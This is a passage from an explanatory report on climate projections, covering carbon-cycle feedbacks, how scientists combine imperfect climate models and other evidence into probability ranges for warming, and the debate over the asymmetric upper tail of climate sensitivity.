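| RCP8.5 (very high) | 4.6 °C (3.3–6.0) | 4.7 °C (2.9–6.7) | 4.9 °C (3.1–7.7) |

The averages hardly change, because the fixed concentrations already included a typical response. The ranges widen at both ends, but more at the top. The analysis is several years old, and its highest values pair very sensitive climate models with the most extreme carbon-cycle result. Newer models have not settled the question, and Swann and colleagues describe the spread in projected land uptake as "stubbornly large".

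### After emissions fall

If people stop emitting carbon dioxide and start removing it from the air, land and oceans will release some of what they absorbed. *Carbon cycle response to temperature overshoot beyond 2 °C* examines a scenario where temperatures peak and then decline. In it, land and oceans both absorb less carbon from the 2040s and become carbon sources for part of the 22nd century. In *Multi-century dynamics of the climate and carbon cycle*, Koven and colleagues also found that the ocean becomes a source in an overshoot scenario. With high emissions, it continues to absorb carbon, though less effectively.

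Much of this release occurs because carbon dioxide fertilization and ocean uptake reverse as the atmospheric concentration falls. The release makes cooling the planet harder, but it is not evidence that warming has set off a new source of carbon.

Long simulations also show amplifying feedbacks that have little effect by 2100. Kaufhold and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming*, simulated the next thousand years under low to moderate emissions, with climate sensitivities from 2 to 5 °C. Their simplified Earth system model calculates carbon dioxide and methane as the climate changes. Carbon feedbacks increased the later warming, and peak temperatures could go well above 2 °C even in scenarios usually considered safe.

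The effect grows with climate sensitivity, because a more sensitive planet warms more from the same emissions, releases more carbon, and warms further from that carbon. The highest temperatures therefore depend on a sensitivity well above the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. They also come from a single model, so they don't show how much the result would change if the model's soils or wetlands responded differently.

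## How do scientists turn imperfect models into a range of future warming?

Every climate model projects a different amount of warming for the same emissions, and none is good enough to rely on alone. Scientists use several methods to turn these projections into a range with a probability attached. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) defines a "likely" range as one with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, and a "very likely" range as one with at least a 90% chance. Most of the methods can't pick up the effect of a feedback that the models lack, but some can.

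### Comparing many models

The simplest method is to run the same experiment on many models and look at the spread. Zelinka and colleagues found that climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5 models and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6 models. According to the IPCC, clouds account for about 70% of the differences in sensitivity. Modellers can also swap parts of a model to find out where differences come from. Winton and colleagues (2013) found that replacing one model's atmosphere changed its sensitivity by 1.4 °C, while replacing its ocean changed it by less than 0.05 °C.

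The spread shows how much depends on the modellers' choices, but it doesn't give probabilities. If 20 out of 30 models have a sensitivity below 4 °C, that does not mean there is a two-thirds chance that the real sensitivity is too. Modelling centres borrow code and sometimes whole components from each other, so the IPCC describes their models as families rather than independent attempts. Ten models that share an atmosphere component may provide little more evidence than one.

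Modellers also adjust or abandon versions that give strange results, and may never publish them. That can narrow the spread of projections without anyone having learned more about the climate. Some modellers may also use the observed warming as a guide while building a model. If so, a good match with that record is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

The spread also shows no uncertainty about a process that every model omits, such as wetland methane in the IPCC's 2021 comparison.

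### Changing the settings of one model

Scientists can also vary the numbers in a single model's parameterizations. The best-known example is climateprediction.net, which ran a British climate model on volunteers' home computers. Stainforth and colleagues (2005) reported on more than 2,000 runs that varied six settings, mostly for clouds and rain. Sensitivities ranged from below 2 °C to above 11 °C among versions that simulated today's climate about as well as other models did.

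A model can therefore simulate today's climate realistically and still have an extreme sensitivity. But the experiment couldn't show how probable an extreme sensitivity is, because the number of very sensitive model versions depended on which settings the researchers varied and by how much. The IPCC notes that experiments of this kind often produce unrealistic climates.

Rowlands and colleagues (2012) ran several thousand versions of a climate model and kept those that simulated a reasonable climate and reproduced the observed warming. Under a mid-range emissions scenario, the remaining versions still projected that 2050 would be 1.4 to 3 °C warmer than 1961–1990, a range that came mostly from differences in how their clouds responded.

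Changing a model's settings can't correct faulty equations. In *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues give the example of a model whose best settings for the Amazon rainforest differed from its best settings for Indonesia's. No settings suited both, which implies that the equations were wrong or incomplete. Researchers also can't learn anything about a feedback by varying the settings of a model that doesn't include it.

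### Weighting models by skill and independence

A plain average counts a poor model as much as a good one, and counts near-copies several times over. Reto Knutti and colleagues developed a scheme that corrects for both. Each model gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(D/a)²) / (1 + the sum of exp(−(S/b)²) over all other models)

Here D measures how far a model is from observations, and S measures how far it is from each other model. The constants a and b set how strict the scheme is. A model that fits the observations badly has a large D, so its weight is close to zero. If two models are identical, their S is zero, which adds 1 to each one's denominator. If no other models are similar to them, each gets half its normal weight, so together they count as one model.

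Researchers have to choose the two constants and the observations. To test their choices, they can treat a run from an older model as if it were the real world. They weight the newer models by how well they match the first part of that run, then check whether the weighted range contains the warming in the rest of the run. The test can't reveal a mistake shared by the old and new models.

Weighting also can't extend the range beyond the hottest or coolest model. If all the models lack the same amplifying feedback, the weighted range will be too low.

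### Emergent constraints

Hall and Qu's test of the spring thaw used an emergent constraint, a relationship across models between something scientists can measure now and a change later. Many researchers have looked for similar relationships to estimate climate sensitivity itself.

The estimates depend on what the studies measure. According to the IPCC, studies of tropical low clouds give central estimates of 3.5 to 4 °C, while those that use global or near-global temperature and energy changes give 2.4 to 3.3 °C. The IPCC left the low-cloud studies out of its estimate because they rely on the models getting every other feedback right. If the models are missing a dampening feedback from shrinking anvil clouds, for example, the low-cloud estimates will be too high however good the cloud measurements are.

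Sanderson and colleagues use climateprediction.net to show how the method can fail. Piani and colleagues (2005) had found strong relationships between present-day climate and climate sensitivity across the project's thousands of runs. But these relationships predicted the sensitivities of CMIP models badly.

The reason is that every version in the experiment used the same equations, with only a few settings changed. If one setting affects both today's cloud cover and future warming, the two will be related across the versions, whether or not they are related in the real world. CMIP models differ more from one another, but many share the same simplifications, so they can have a milder form of this problem. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a strong relationship may even be a sign that the models are too alike.

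The method is safer when the two quantities are of the same kind, as when researchers use warming since the 1970s to estimate the transient response. The reason a model warms then matters less. But the estimate will still be wrong if all the models lack a feedback that strengthens later in the century.

None of the emergent-constraint studies the IPCC reviewed had a 90% range extending above 5 °C, and several stopped near 4 °C. The IPCC settled on 1.5 to 5 °C rather than combining the studies into a very narrow range, because many of them reuse the same models and they may contain errors nobody has found yet.

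### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, estimated climate sensitivity by combining estimates of each known feedback, the record of warming since the 19th century, and the temperatures of past cold and warm periods. They used models to interpret this evidence but did not count the models' own sensitivities as evidence.

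The researchers combined the evidence using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities. The calculation starts with a probability, called the prior, for each possible sensitivity. For each sensitivity, the researchers work out how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. They multiply this by the prior, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 3 °C and 5 °C are possible and that they are equally probable at first. The feedback evidence is 2 times more probable if the answer is 3 °C than if it is 5 °C, the historical record 1.5 times, and the evidence from past climates 4 times. The odds in favour of 3 °C are then 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. Without the evidence from past climates, they would be 3 to 1, or 75%. Three moderately informative pieces of evidence can therefore produce a confident answer if they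 don't share the same errors.

Sherwood and colleagues got a central estimate of 3.1 °C, then repeated the calculation with parts of the evidence removed or the assumptions changed.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| All sensitivities equally probable at the start | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Without feedback estimates | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
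| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 °C | 2.2–6.4 °C |
| More room for surprises in the evidence | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.2–4.9 °C |

The main calculation uses a prior in which all strengths of each feedback are equally probable. The second row instead uses a prior in which all sensitivities are equally probable, which raises the upper end of the range much more than the lower end. Sherwood and colleagues preferred the first prior because the second implies, before any evidence is considered, that feedbacks tend to offset each other.

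After considering which tests were plausible, they concluded that the 66% range could lie anywhere between 2.3 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 2013 range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so nearly all the narrowing was at the low end.

This method is more likely than a collection of models to reveal a missed feedback. The historical record and past climates come from the real planet, so they include the effects of feedbacks nobody has thought of. The feedback estimates cover only known processes, so a large omission might make them disagree with the other evidence. But the historical record reveals only feedbacks that have already started, and none of this evidence measures carbon feedbacks, because climate sensitivity is defined for a set amount of carbon dioxide.

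For the sensitivity to exceed 4.5 °C, all three kinds of evidence would have to be misleading at once. This would mean that clouds amplify warming more than satellites and detailed simulations indicate. It would also mean that air pollution has hidden nearly as much warming as scientists consider plausible, or that the unusual pattern of ocean warming has held back a lot of warming. Finally, it would mean that dust and ice sheets cooled the planet much less during the last ice age than scientists think, or that feedbacks were much weaker in that cold climate than they are now. Sherwood and colleagues judge this unlikely, but they find the case against a very high sensitivity weaker than the case against a very low one.

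### How much depends on judgement

Two members of the team, Marvel and Webb (2025), later examined how much their result depended on choices that other experts might have made differently. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, they calculated sensitivity from the last ice age alone, using two published sets of estimates for the cooling and its causes. One set gave 1.2 to 3.7 °C and the other 2.6 to 4.7 °C.

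They also describe a trap they call the Twin Peaks problem. If one kind of evidence points to a sensitivity near 2 °C and another to one near 4 °C, with little overlap, multiplying the probabilities leaves a narrow peak around 3 °C, so the more the evidence conflicts, the more certain the answer looks. It may be that only 3 °C fits both kinds of evidence, or the two may be measuring different things, for instance because feedbacks in an ice age differ from feedbacks today.

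Marvel and Webb suggest running the calculation with several sets of equations and giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better. In their example, allowing feedbacks to differ in a cold climate made the evidence 33% more probable with one set of ice-age estimates, but 7% less probable with the other. The best equations therefore depend on which ice-age estimates one trusts.

Other researchers have rerun the 2020 calculation with new evidence. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* corrected the ice-age evidence to account for where the planet cooled, which lowered the estimate of climate sensitivity. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* updated only the estimate of how cloud opacity changes.

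### The IPCC's range and the "hot" models

In 2021 the IPCC weighed similar evidence together with emergent constraints. Rounded to the nearest half degree, its best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Its best estimate of the transient response is 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C.

Adding up the IPCC's central estimates of individual feedbacks gives a feedback parameter of −1.16 watts per square metre per °C, which implies 3.4 °C. The other evidence lowered the best estimate to 3 °C, which corresponds to a parameter of −1.3. The IPCC has only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C, because most of the individual lines of evidence can't firmly rule out higher values.

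The models' own sensitivities were not used directly. They had been the IPCC's main evidence until its 2001 report, and had usually fallen within or close to the range it chose. But Schmidt and Hausfather, in *Hot models and assessed warming*, report that about 30% of the new CMIP6 models had a sensitivity higher than any CMIP5 model, mainly because of changes to clouds. Averaging all the models would have raised projected warming.

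The IPCC did not reject models just because their sensitivity was high. It compared them with observations:

- **Warming since the 19th century** barely separates the models. A very sensitive model can match it if its air pollution also cools the planet strongly.
- **Warming since the 1970s** is a better test, because the cooling from pollution changed less over that period. Most models with a sensitivity above 5 °C warmed too much.
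- **Past climates** also count against them. The few very sensitive models that simulated the last ice age and two warm periods all fell outside the very likely temperature ranges.

Comparing models with warming since the 1970s may make the sensitive ones look less accurate than they are, because the pattern of ocean warming probably slowed global warming for part of that time. Evidence from past climates avoids this problem but has larger uncertainties. The IPCC therefore kept the sensitive models as examples of an unlikely but dangerous outcome, rather than ruling that outcome out.

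### From sensitivity to projected warming

To get from a range of sensitivities to a range of temperatures in 2100, scientists use emulators such as MAGICC and FaIR. A basic emulator replaces the atmosphere and ocean with a few equations for the heat in a surface layer and in the deep ocean. The main one is:

heat gained by the surface layer = forcing + (feedback parameter × warming) − heat passed to the deep ocean

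A run takes a fraction of a second, so researchers can try thousands of combinations of forcing, feedback and ocean heat uptake. They keep the combinations that agree with observed warming and the assessed ranges, then use those to project warming under each emissions scenario.

For its main projections, the IPCC averaged two ranges. One came from an emulator set to match the IPCC's assessed climate sensitivity and transient response, and the other from CMIP6 models after adjusting for how well they matched observations. The table gives the published warming for 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900.

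| Human emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.4 °C |
| Middle (SSP2-4.5) | 2.7 °C | 2.1–3.5 °C |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 3.6 °C | 2.8–4.6 °C |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 4.4 °C | 3.3–5.7 °C |

These ranges are for fixed greenhouse gas concentrations, so they leave out the uncertainty in carbon feedbacks.

An emulator also can't supply local rainfall or daily extremes. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that researchers who study the effects of climate change therefore still need the full models, but a simple average of those includes too many hot ones. A related comment in *Nature*, *Climate simulations (2022)*, urged these researchers to follow the IPCC in judging models by how well they reproduce other evidence. One way to avoid the problem is to report what happens at 2 °C or 3 °C of warming, regardless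 of when each model reaches that level. A study that drops the hot models altogether can miss the worst cases.

### Using the record to choose between equations

Most of these methods vary the numbers in a fixed set of equations. Cael and colleagues (2022), in *Climate nonlinearities*, treated the choice of equation as another unknown. They started with a simple model that economists use to estimate climate damage:

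heat gained = forcing − (heat lost per degree × warming)

They then wrote five variations. In two, the planet's capacity to store heat changes with temperature or with forcing. In two others, the heat lost per degree changes with temperature or with forcing. The last adds a feedback that builds up over decades. They gave the original and all five variations the same prior probability, about 17%, and used Bayes' rule to compare them with global temperatures from 1850 to 2020.

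The version in which heat loss changes with temperature was the most probable, at 45%. Within that version, there was a 98% chance that the planet sheds more heat per degree as it gets warmer, which dampens warming. Taken at face value, this is evidence that future warming will be lower than most forecasts.

Cael and colleagues question this result because Earth system models usually show the opposite. They think it probably reflects the pattern effect, because an equation that contains only the global average temperature can't distinguish a temporary pattern of ocean warming from a lasting change in feedbacks. The pattern is unlikely to continue, so the favoured version may underestimate future warming.

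Their finding about the size of the uncertainty is more reliable. The other five versions together kept 55% of the probability, and their projections diverge. Under a fairly high emissions scenario, not knowing the right equation caused about twice as much uncertainty in the temperature in 2100 as not knowing the right numbers, and almost three times as much by 2300.

That ratio applies to very simple models fitted to a single temperature record, and other evidence would narrow the choice of equation. Cael and colleagues tried adding evidence from past climates, but the preferred equation depended heavily on which periods they used. They also tested only one change to the equation at a time. Still, a range based on one set of equations can be much too narrow even when those equations fit the past well.

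### Allowing for what no model contains

Scientists have several ways to allow for processes that are missing from every model. The crudest is to state less confidence than the model results imply. In its 2013 report, the IPCC described the range that contained 90% of the CMIP5 projections for 2100 as only "likely". This allowed for errors in either direction, but the IPCC judged the size of the allowance rather than calculating it.

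In 2021 the IPCC decided not to add an extra margin for "unknown unknowns" to its combined range for climate sensitivity. It had already widened the ranges for individual lines of evidence, and it thought it improbable that all of them were biased in the same direction. That argument is reasonable for fast feedbacks such as clouds, which affect all the evidence, but it doesn't apply to errors in modeling the carbon cycle, which the definition of climate sensitivity leaves out.

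**An added term in the carbon budget.** The IPCC handles some missing carbon feedbacks with a separate correction. In simplified form, its remaining carbon budget is:

budget = (warming still allowed − warming expected from other gases) / warming per tonne of carbon dioxide − unmodelled feedbacks

The IPCC's 2021 report put the last term at 26 ± 97 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each further degree of warming. Thawing permafrost accounts for about 66 billion tonnes per degree, so the other effects in the term, such as changes in natural airborne particles, must offset more than half of that on average. Because the uncertainty is nearly four times the central figure, the IPCC expected these feedbacks to shrink the budget slightly but thought there was a substantial chance they would enlarge it.

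The later estimate by Schädel, Gasser and colleagues, which adds abrupt thaw and fire, reduces the budget for 2 °C by a further 175 billion tonnes. That is above the upper end of the IPCC's range, which is 123 billion tonnes for a full degree of further warming, and less than a degree remains before 2 °C.

When models are too poor to give a range, researchers can ask specialists for one. In a structured elicitation, each expert gives a low, a central and a high value for the same quantity. Bamber and colleagues (2019) did this with 22 ice sheet specialists. They first asked questions with known answers, then gave more weight to experts whose ranges had been accurate and informative. For a world 5 °C warmer, the combined answers implied at least a 5% chance that sea level would rise by more than 2 metres by 2100.

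Experts can draw on field observations and knowledge of what models get wrong, but they have read the same papers and may share blind spots. Marvel and Webb propose that experts only give priors for particular quantities, which the evidence then updates. If one expert is very sure of a value that the evidence contradicts, Bayes' rule automatically reduces that expert's influence on the combined result.

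Scientists can describe an unlikely outcome without giving it a probability by using a storyline, which sets out a plausible chain of events and works through the consequences. One example is the list of things that would all have to be true for climate sensitivity to be above 4.5 °C. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of storyline methods, found that only three of the 57 articles in the relevant group applied them to climate sensitivity.

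The IPCC's best-known storyline concerns sea level. Under very high emissions, the IPCC's likely range for the rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres, but this leaves out several ice-sheet processes that scientists don't understand well. In the storyline, the floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up sooner than models project. This exposes tall ice cliffs, which collapse under their own weight, so the ice behind them flows into the sea faster. Greenland also melts faster than expected. The IPCC couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, though it had low confidence in both figures.

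For someone designing a flood barrier to last a century, the 2-metre case may matter more than the central estimate. The IPCC's 2021 summary, as reproduced in ResilienceLinks' *Climate Change*, likewise says that warming well above the very likely range can't be excluded and should be part of risk assessment. But storylines like these don't change the central forecast, and a reader who looks only at the likely range will miss them.

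### What emissions-driven runs will change

CMIP7 puts more emphasis on emissions-driven runs, so differences in how much carbon the land and oceans absorb will affect the projected temperatures. These differences should widen the temperature range, as they did in Carbon Brief's estimate.

In the new runs, each model also calculates today's carbon dioxide concentration from past emissions, so researchers can compare the result with measurements. They can't do this test when concentrations are fixed in advance. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) found that models with too much carbon dioxide in the air today tend to keep having too much in the future. An error in today's value therefore suggests that the forecast may be wrong too, and researchers may be able to use that error to correct the forecast.

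The disadvantage is that results will be harder to compare. If one model warms more than another, its clouds may be more sensitive, or its forests may have absorbed less carbon. Modellers will still need some runs with fixed concentrations to separate the two.

Most models will still use fixed methane concentrations, so extra methane from wetlands won't affect the temperatures they project. As more models include permafrost carbon, the IPCC will have to reduce the separate term for it in its carbon budget to avoid counting the same carbon twice.

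## Does uncertainty about feedbacks by itself raise expected warming?

Uncertainty about the strength of feedbacks raises the average of the possible warming outcomes, but not the median. *Missing feedbacks, asymmetric uncertainties, and the underestimation of future warming* (Torn and Harte, 2006) gives this as one of two reasons for concluding that the future will probably "be hotter than we think". The other is that climate models left out an amplifying feedback, the extra carbon dioxide and methane that enter the air when the planet warms.

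The two arguments are independent. Models could lack an amplifying feedback even if scientists knew every other feedback exactly, and uncertainty would be lopsided even if models included every feedback.

### A missing feedback in the ice-core record

Torn and Harte used the last 360,000 years of the temperature and greenhouse gas record preserved in ice from Vostok, Antarctica. Over that time, carbon dioxide and methane rose and fell with temperature. Changes in sunlight set the timing of the ice ages but were too weak to explain how much the temperature changed. Torn and Harte knew of nothing besides temperature that could have driven the changes in the gases, so they treated those changes as a response to temperature.

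They then estimated the feedback factor by multiplying two numbers. One is how much carbon dioxide rose for each degree of warming, which was 9.1 parts per million. The other is how much each extra part per million warms the planet before other feedbacks act. Doubling carbon dioxide from 275 to 550 parts per million brings 1.2 °C, so:

feedback factor = (1.2 / 275) × 9.1 = 0.040

That calculation uses the temperature at Vostok. The Southern Hemisphere as a whole warmed less than Antarctica, so the same rise in carbon dioxide works out at 14.6 parts per million per degree, and the feedback factor at 0.064. Methane adds 0.002 or 0.003. The total is 0.042 to 0.067, which Torn and Harte call the gain. (Other researchers use "gain" for the whole multiplier, 1/(1 − f).)

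At the time, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which implies a feedback factor between 0.20 and 0.73. Adding the carbon feedback raises the factor's limits to about 0.24 and 0.80, and the warming range to 1.6 to 6.0 °C. The top of the range rises by 1.5 °C but the bottom by only 0.1 °C, because the new feedback amplifies all the others. The new range is the warming from human emissions that would have doubled carbon dioxide if warming had not released more. Climate sensitivity as usually defined leaves out this carbon cycle response.

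The result depends on several assumptions. If something other than temperature caused part of the rise in carbon dioxide, the feedback is weaker than calculated. The record may also overstate the feedback over a century, because the ice ages gave slow processes, such as changes in ocean chemistry and the spread of forests, thousands of years to act. But it may instead understate the feedback, because plants spread over newly exposed land after the last ice age and absorbed carbon, and nothing comparable will happen now. Torn and Harte acknowledge both possibilities, and also that future temperatures and gas concentrations will lie outside the range of the record.

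With the IPCC's current best estimate of 3 °C, which corresponds to a feedback factor of 0.6, their carbon feedback would raise long-run warming to between 3.4 and 3.6 °C. Adding that full increase to today's projections would count part of it twice, because the concentrations that modellers prescribe already include a typical weakening of the land and ocean sinks.

### Why equal errors have unequal effects

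Suppose the best estimate of the feedback factor is 0.6, which gives 3.0 °C of warming. If the true value is 0.7, the warming is 4.0 °C, and if it is 0.5, the warming is 2.4 °C. The error is the same size in both cases, but one adds 1.0 °C and the other removes only 0.6 °C. The average of 4.0 and 2.4 is 3.2 °C, so the uncertainty raises the average by 0.2 °C.

Calculus shows that this happens for any feedback factor below 1. The slope of the warming formula, which is how fast warming grows as f grows, is:

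slope = 1.2 / (1 − f)²

At f = 0.5, raising f by 0.01 adds about 0.05 °C. At f = 0.7 it adds about 0.13 °C. The second derivative is the rate at which the slope itself changes:

second derivative = 2 × 1.2 / (1 − f)³

This is positive whenever f is below 1, so the curve always bends upwards. The average warming at two values equally far above and below a given f is therefore higher than the warming at f itself. The difference depends on f. On a planet with no other feedbacks, an error of 0.1 in either direction gives 1.33 or 1.09 °C, and the average is only 0.01 °C above the original 1.2 °C.

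Unless missed feedbacks are very large, whether they tend to amplify or dampen warming matters much more than the bend in the curve of warming against f. Starting from f = 0.6, an overlooked feedback with a factor of 0.05 adds 0.43 °C if it definitely amplifies warming. If it is equally likely to amplify or dampen warming, it adds an average of just 0.05 °C, about a ninth as much.

The asymmetry also doesn't make warming above the central forecast more likely than warming below it. If feedback values of 0.5 and 0.7 are equally probable, so are warmings of 2.4 and 4.0 °C, and the chance of exceeding 3.0 °C is still one in two. Torn and Harte's argument works if risk is defined, as they define it, as the probability of an outcome multiplied by its consequences. But their claim that the future will probably be hotter than forecast also depends on the missing carbon feedback.

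### From uncertain feedbacks to a range of warming

Roe and Baker extended this reasoning from two possible values to a full probability distribution. They assumed that errors in f follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and calculated the resulting distribution of warming.

Each amount of warming T corresponds to exactly one feedback factor, f = 1 − 1.2/T. The slope of that relationship is 1.2/T², which shows how much of the range of f each degree of warming covers. Multiplying the two gives the probability density (the probability per degree) of each amount of warming:

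density at T = (density of f at 1 − 1.2/T) × 1.2/T²

One degree of warming corresponds to a change of about 0.21 in f around 2.4 °C, but only 0.03 around 6 °C. High values of f therefore spread over a wide range of temperatures, which gives the distribution of warming a long, thin upper tail.

The table applies the formula to a central feedback factor of 0.6.

| Standard deviation of f | Median warming | 90% range | Chance of more than 4.5 °C |
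|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 °C | 2.5–3.8 °C | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.0 °C | 2.1–5.1 °C | 9% |
| 0.15 | 3.0 °C | 1.9–7.8 °C | 19% |

The median stays at 3.0 °C because half of the values of f are always above 0.6 and half below. Only the outer parts of the distribution move, and the upper part moves much further than the lower.

The middle row is very close to the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, and the matching 66% range, 2.4 to 3.9 °C, is close to the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The IPCC's range is therefore already about as asymmetric as this argument implies, so raising its upper limit to account for the asymmetry would count the asymmetry twice.

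Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) point out in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* that the distribution of warming has a median but no finite mean. A bell curve for f gives some probability to values just below 1, where the formula produces enormous warming. At high temperatures, the density shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Calculating the mean requires multiplying the density by T, which leaves 1/T, and the sum of that over all temperatures is infinite.

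The infinity comes from physically impossible temperatures, so it is less alarming than it sounds. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean rounds to 3.2 °C whether the limit on possible warming is set at 8 °C or 24 °C. So with about as much uncertainty as the IPCC reports, the asymmetry raises average long-run warming by about 0.2 °C. With a much wider distribution, the mean would depend heavily on the chosen limit.

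Extreme warming was rare in a simulation from the blog post *This Climate Goes to Eleven* (2007), which drew 10,000 random values of f with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The most extreme value multiplied the no-feedback warming by almost 26, but three-quarters of the values multiplied it by 3 or less.

The basic idea is older than Roe and Baker's paper. *Parameter estimation for computationally intensive nonlinear regression* (2009) credits Schlesinger and Mitchell with quantifying the uncertainties in feedbacks in 1987. It also warns that a skewed shape doesn't show how long the upper tail is. The tail's length depends on the central value of f and the uncertainty in f, which both have to come from evidence about the climate.

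### Does better knowledge of feedbacks narrow the range?

Roe and Baker argued from their formula that learning more about the individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. They had found that the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C hardly changed when they made f less uncertain.

Hannart and colleagues repeated the calculation and got the same numbers, but rejected the conclusion. With a central f of 0.65, the chance of an outcome between 4.5 and 8 °C stays at 18 to 20% for any standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.20, because narrowing the distribution moves some outcomes into this interval across its upper end and others out across its lower end. The chance of landing in a fixed interval is therefore a poor measure of a distribution's width.

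By standard measures, they found, the range of warming narrows roughly in proportion to the range of f:

spread of warming ≈ spread of f × 1.2 / (1 − f)²

At f = 0.65, the multiplier is 9.8. A strong feedback increases the uncertainty in warming, but halving the uncertainty in f still cuts it roughly in half. When the uncertainty in f is larger, reducing it usually reduces the uncertainty in warming by a greater proportion. Hannart and colleagues noted that the models of the time gave a standard deviation of about 0.09 for f, and that the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C falls steeply as the standard deviation drops below that value.

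Roe and Armour accept in their reply, *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (2011), that the range narrows by any measure, but they maintain that the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C is hard to reduce. That is true only while f remains very uncertain. With a central f of 0.65, the formula gives a chance of exceeding 4.5 °C of about a third when the standard deviation of f is 0.20, a fifth when it is 0.10 and a twentieth when it is 0.05.

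The IPCC's later ranges support both sides to some extent. Roe and Baker predicted that the next range would be much like the one published in 2007, and in 2013 it was. The narrower range of 2021 came largely from combining several kinds of evidence, one of the two approaches Roe and Armour had called most promising.

### What happens when the feedback factor is close to 1?

The formula treats f as constant however much the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argue that this fails when f is close to 1, which is where the upper tail comes from. There, the planet loses very little extra heat per degree of warming, so small changes in the feedbacks as it warms, which the formula ignores, become the main limit on the temperature.

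They add a term for those changes:

forcing = Planck response × (1 − f) × warming + a × warming²

The number a measures how much the planet's heat loss strengthens with warming. If f = 1, the first term on the right disappears and the warming is the square root of (forcing / a). Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, so if a is 1, the warming is 2 °C. The warming no longer becomes infinite, and most of the asymmetry disappears.

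Whether this matters for the real climate depends on the size of a. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, collected 12 estimates from published model studies, all between about −0.06 and +0.06. At the top of that range, a feedback factor of 1 would still cause about 8 °C of warming. In four of the 12, a was negative, meaning the climate became more sensitive as it warmed, which makes the upper tail longer. The IPCC has since concluded, with medium confidence, that the real climate also becomes more sensitive as it warms.

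Roe and Armour measured the effect on the shape of the distribution by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the median to the 5th. This ratio is 1 for a symmetric distribution. With a mean f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical for models at the time, the simple formula gives a ratio of 4.0. Setting a to 0.06 lowers the ratio to 2.8, and a would have to be about 20 times higher to bring it to 1.

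Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, object that the 12 estimates leave out part of *a* and assume that *a* stays constant over 7 or 8 °C of warming. The omission would matter if the missing part were large, but they don't estimate its size. They are right that infinite warming is a flaw in the formula, so the undefined mean shouldn't be taken literally. But the evidence doesn't support their view that changes in feedback strength would remove most of the asymmetry.

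### Are errors in the feedback factor really symmetric?

Zaliapin and Ghil also questioned the assumption that f follows a bell curve. Statisticians often assume a bell curve when a quantity is the sum of many independent parts, but Zaliapin and Ghil saw no reason why f should be such a sum. The upper tail of the warming distribution depends on the bell-curve assumption. If large overestimates of f were sufficiently more likely than large underestimates, the distribution of warming could be symmetric, or even have its longer tail at the low end.

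Roe and Armour answer with a calculation that doesn't use climate models. They estimate climate sensitivity from measurements of the present climate:

sensitivity = observed warming × forcing from doubled carbon dioxide / (forcing so far − heat going into the ocean)

In the data they used, the observed warming was 0.76 ± 0.11 °C. The denominator was 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre, with most of the uncertainty coming from air pollution. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, so the central values give a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. The sensitivity would be 8.0 °C if the true denominator were one standard deviation lower, and 1.9 °C if it were one standard deviation higher.

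The asymmetry arises because the most uncertain number is in the denominator. Roe and Armour expect the uncertainty in f to be roughly symmetric because scientists infer f from forcing data, and the uncertainty in forcing is roughly symmetric. In their analysis, the skew would disappear only if the uncertainty in forcing were more than a hundred times smaller. Their argument is a good reason to expect some asymmetry, but it doesn't show that the errors follow an exact bell curve.

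The upper tail also depends on what researchers assume before they look at the evidence. Roe and Baker showed that their formula gives the same result as Bayes' rule when all values of f are equally probable at the start. If all climate sensitivities are equally probable at the start instead, the factor of 1.2/T² disappears and the upper tail gets fatter. This is why the upper limit rose when Sherwood and colleagues tried the second assumption.

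Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, argue that the second assumption is poor. Some researchers had treated every sensitivity from 0 to 20 °C as equally probable, which they regarded as neutral. This implies a 70% chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C before any data are considered. With a range of 0 to 10 °C, the chance is 40%. Changing only the top of the range therefore gives very different upper limits on sensitivity from the same satellite measurements.

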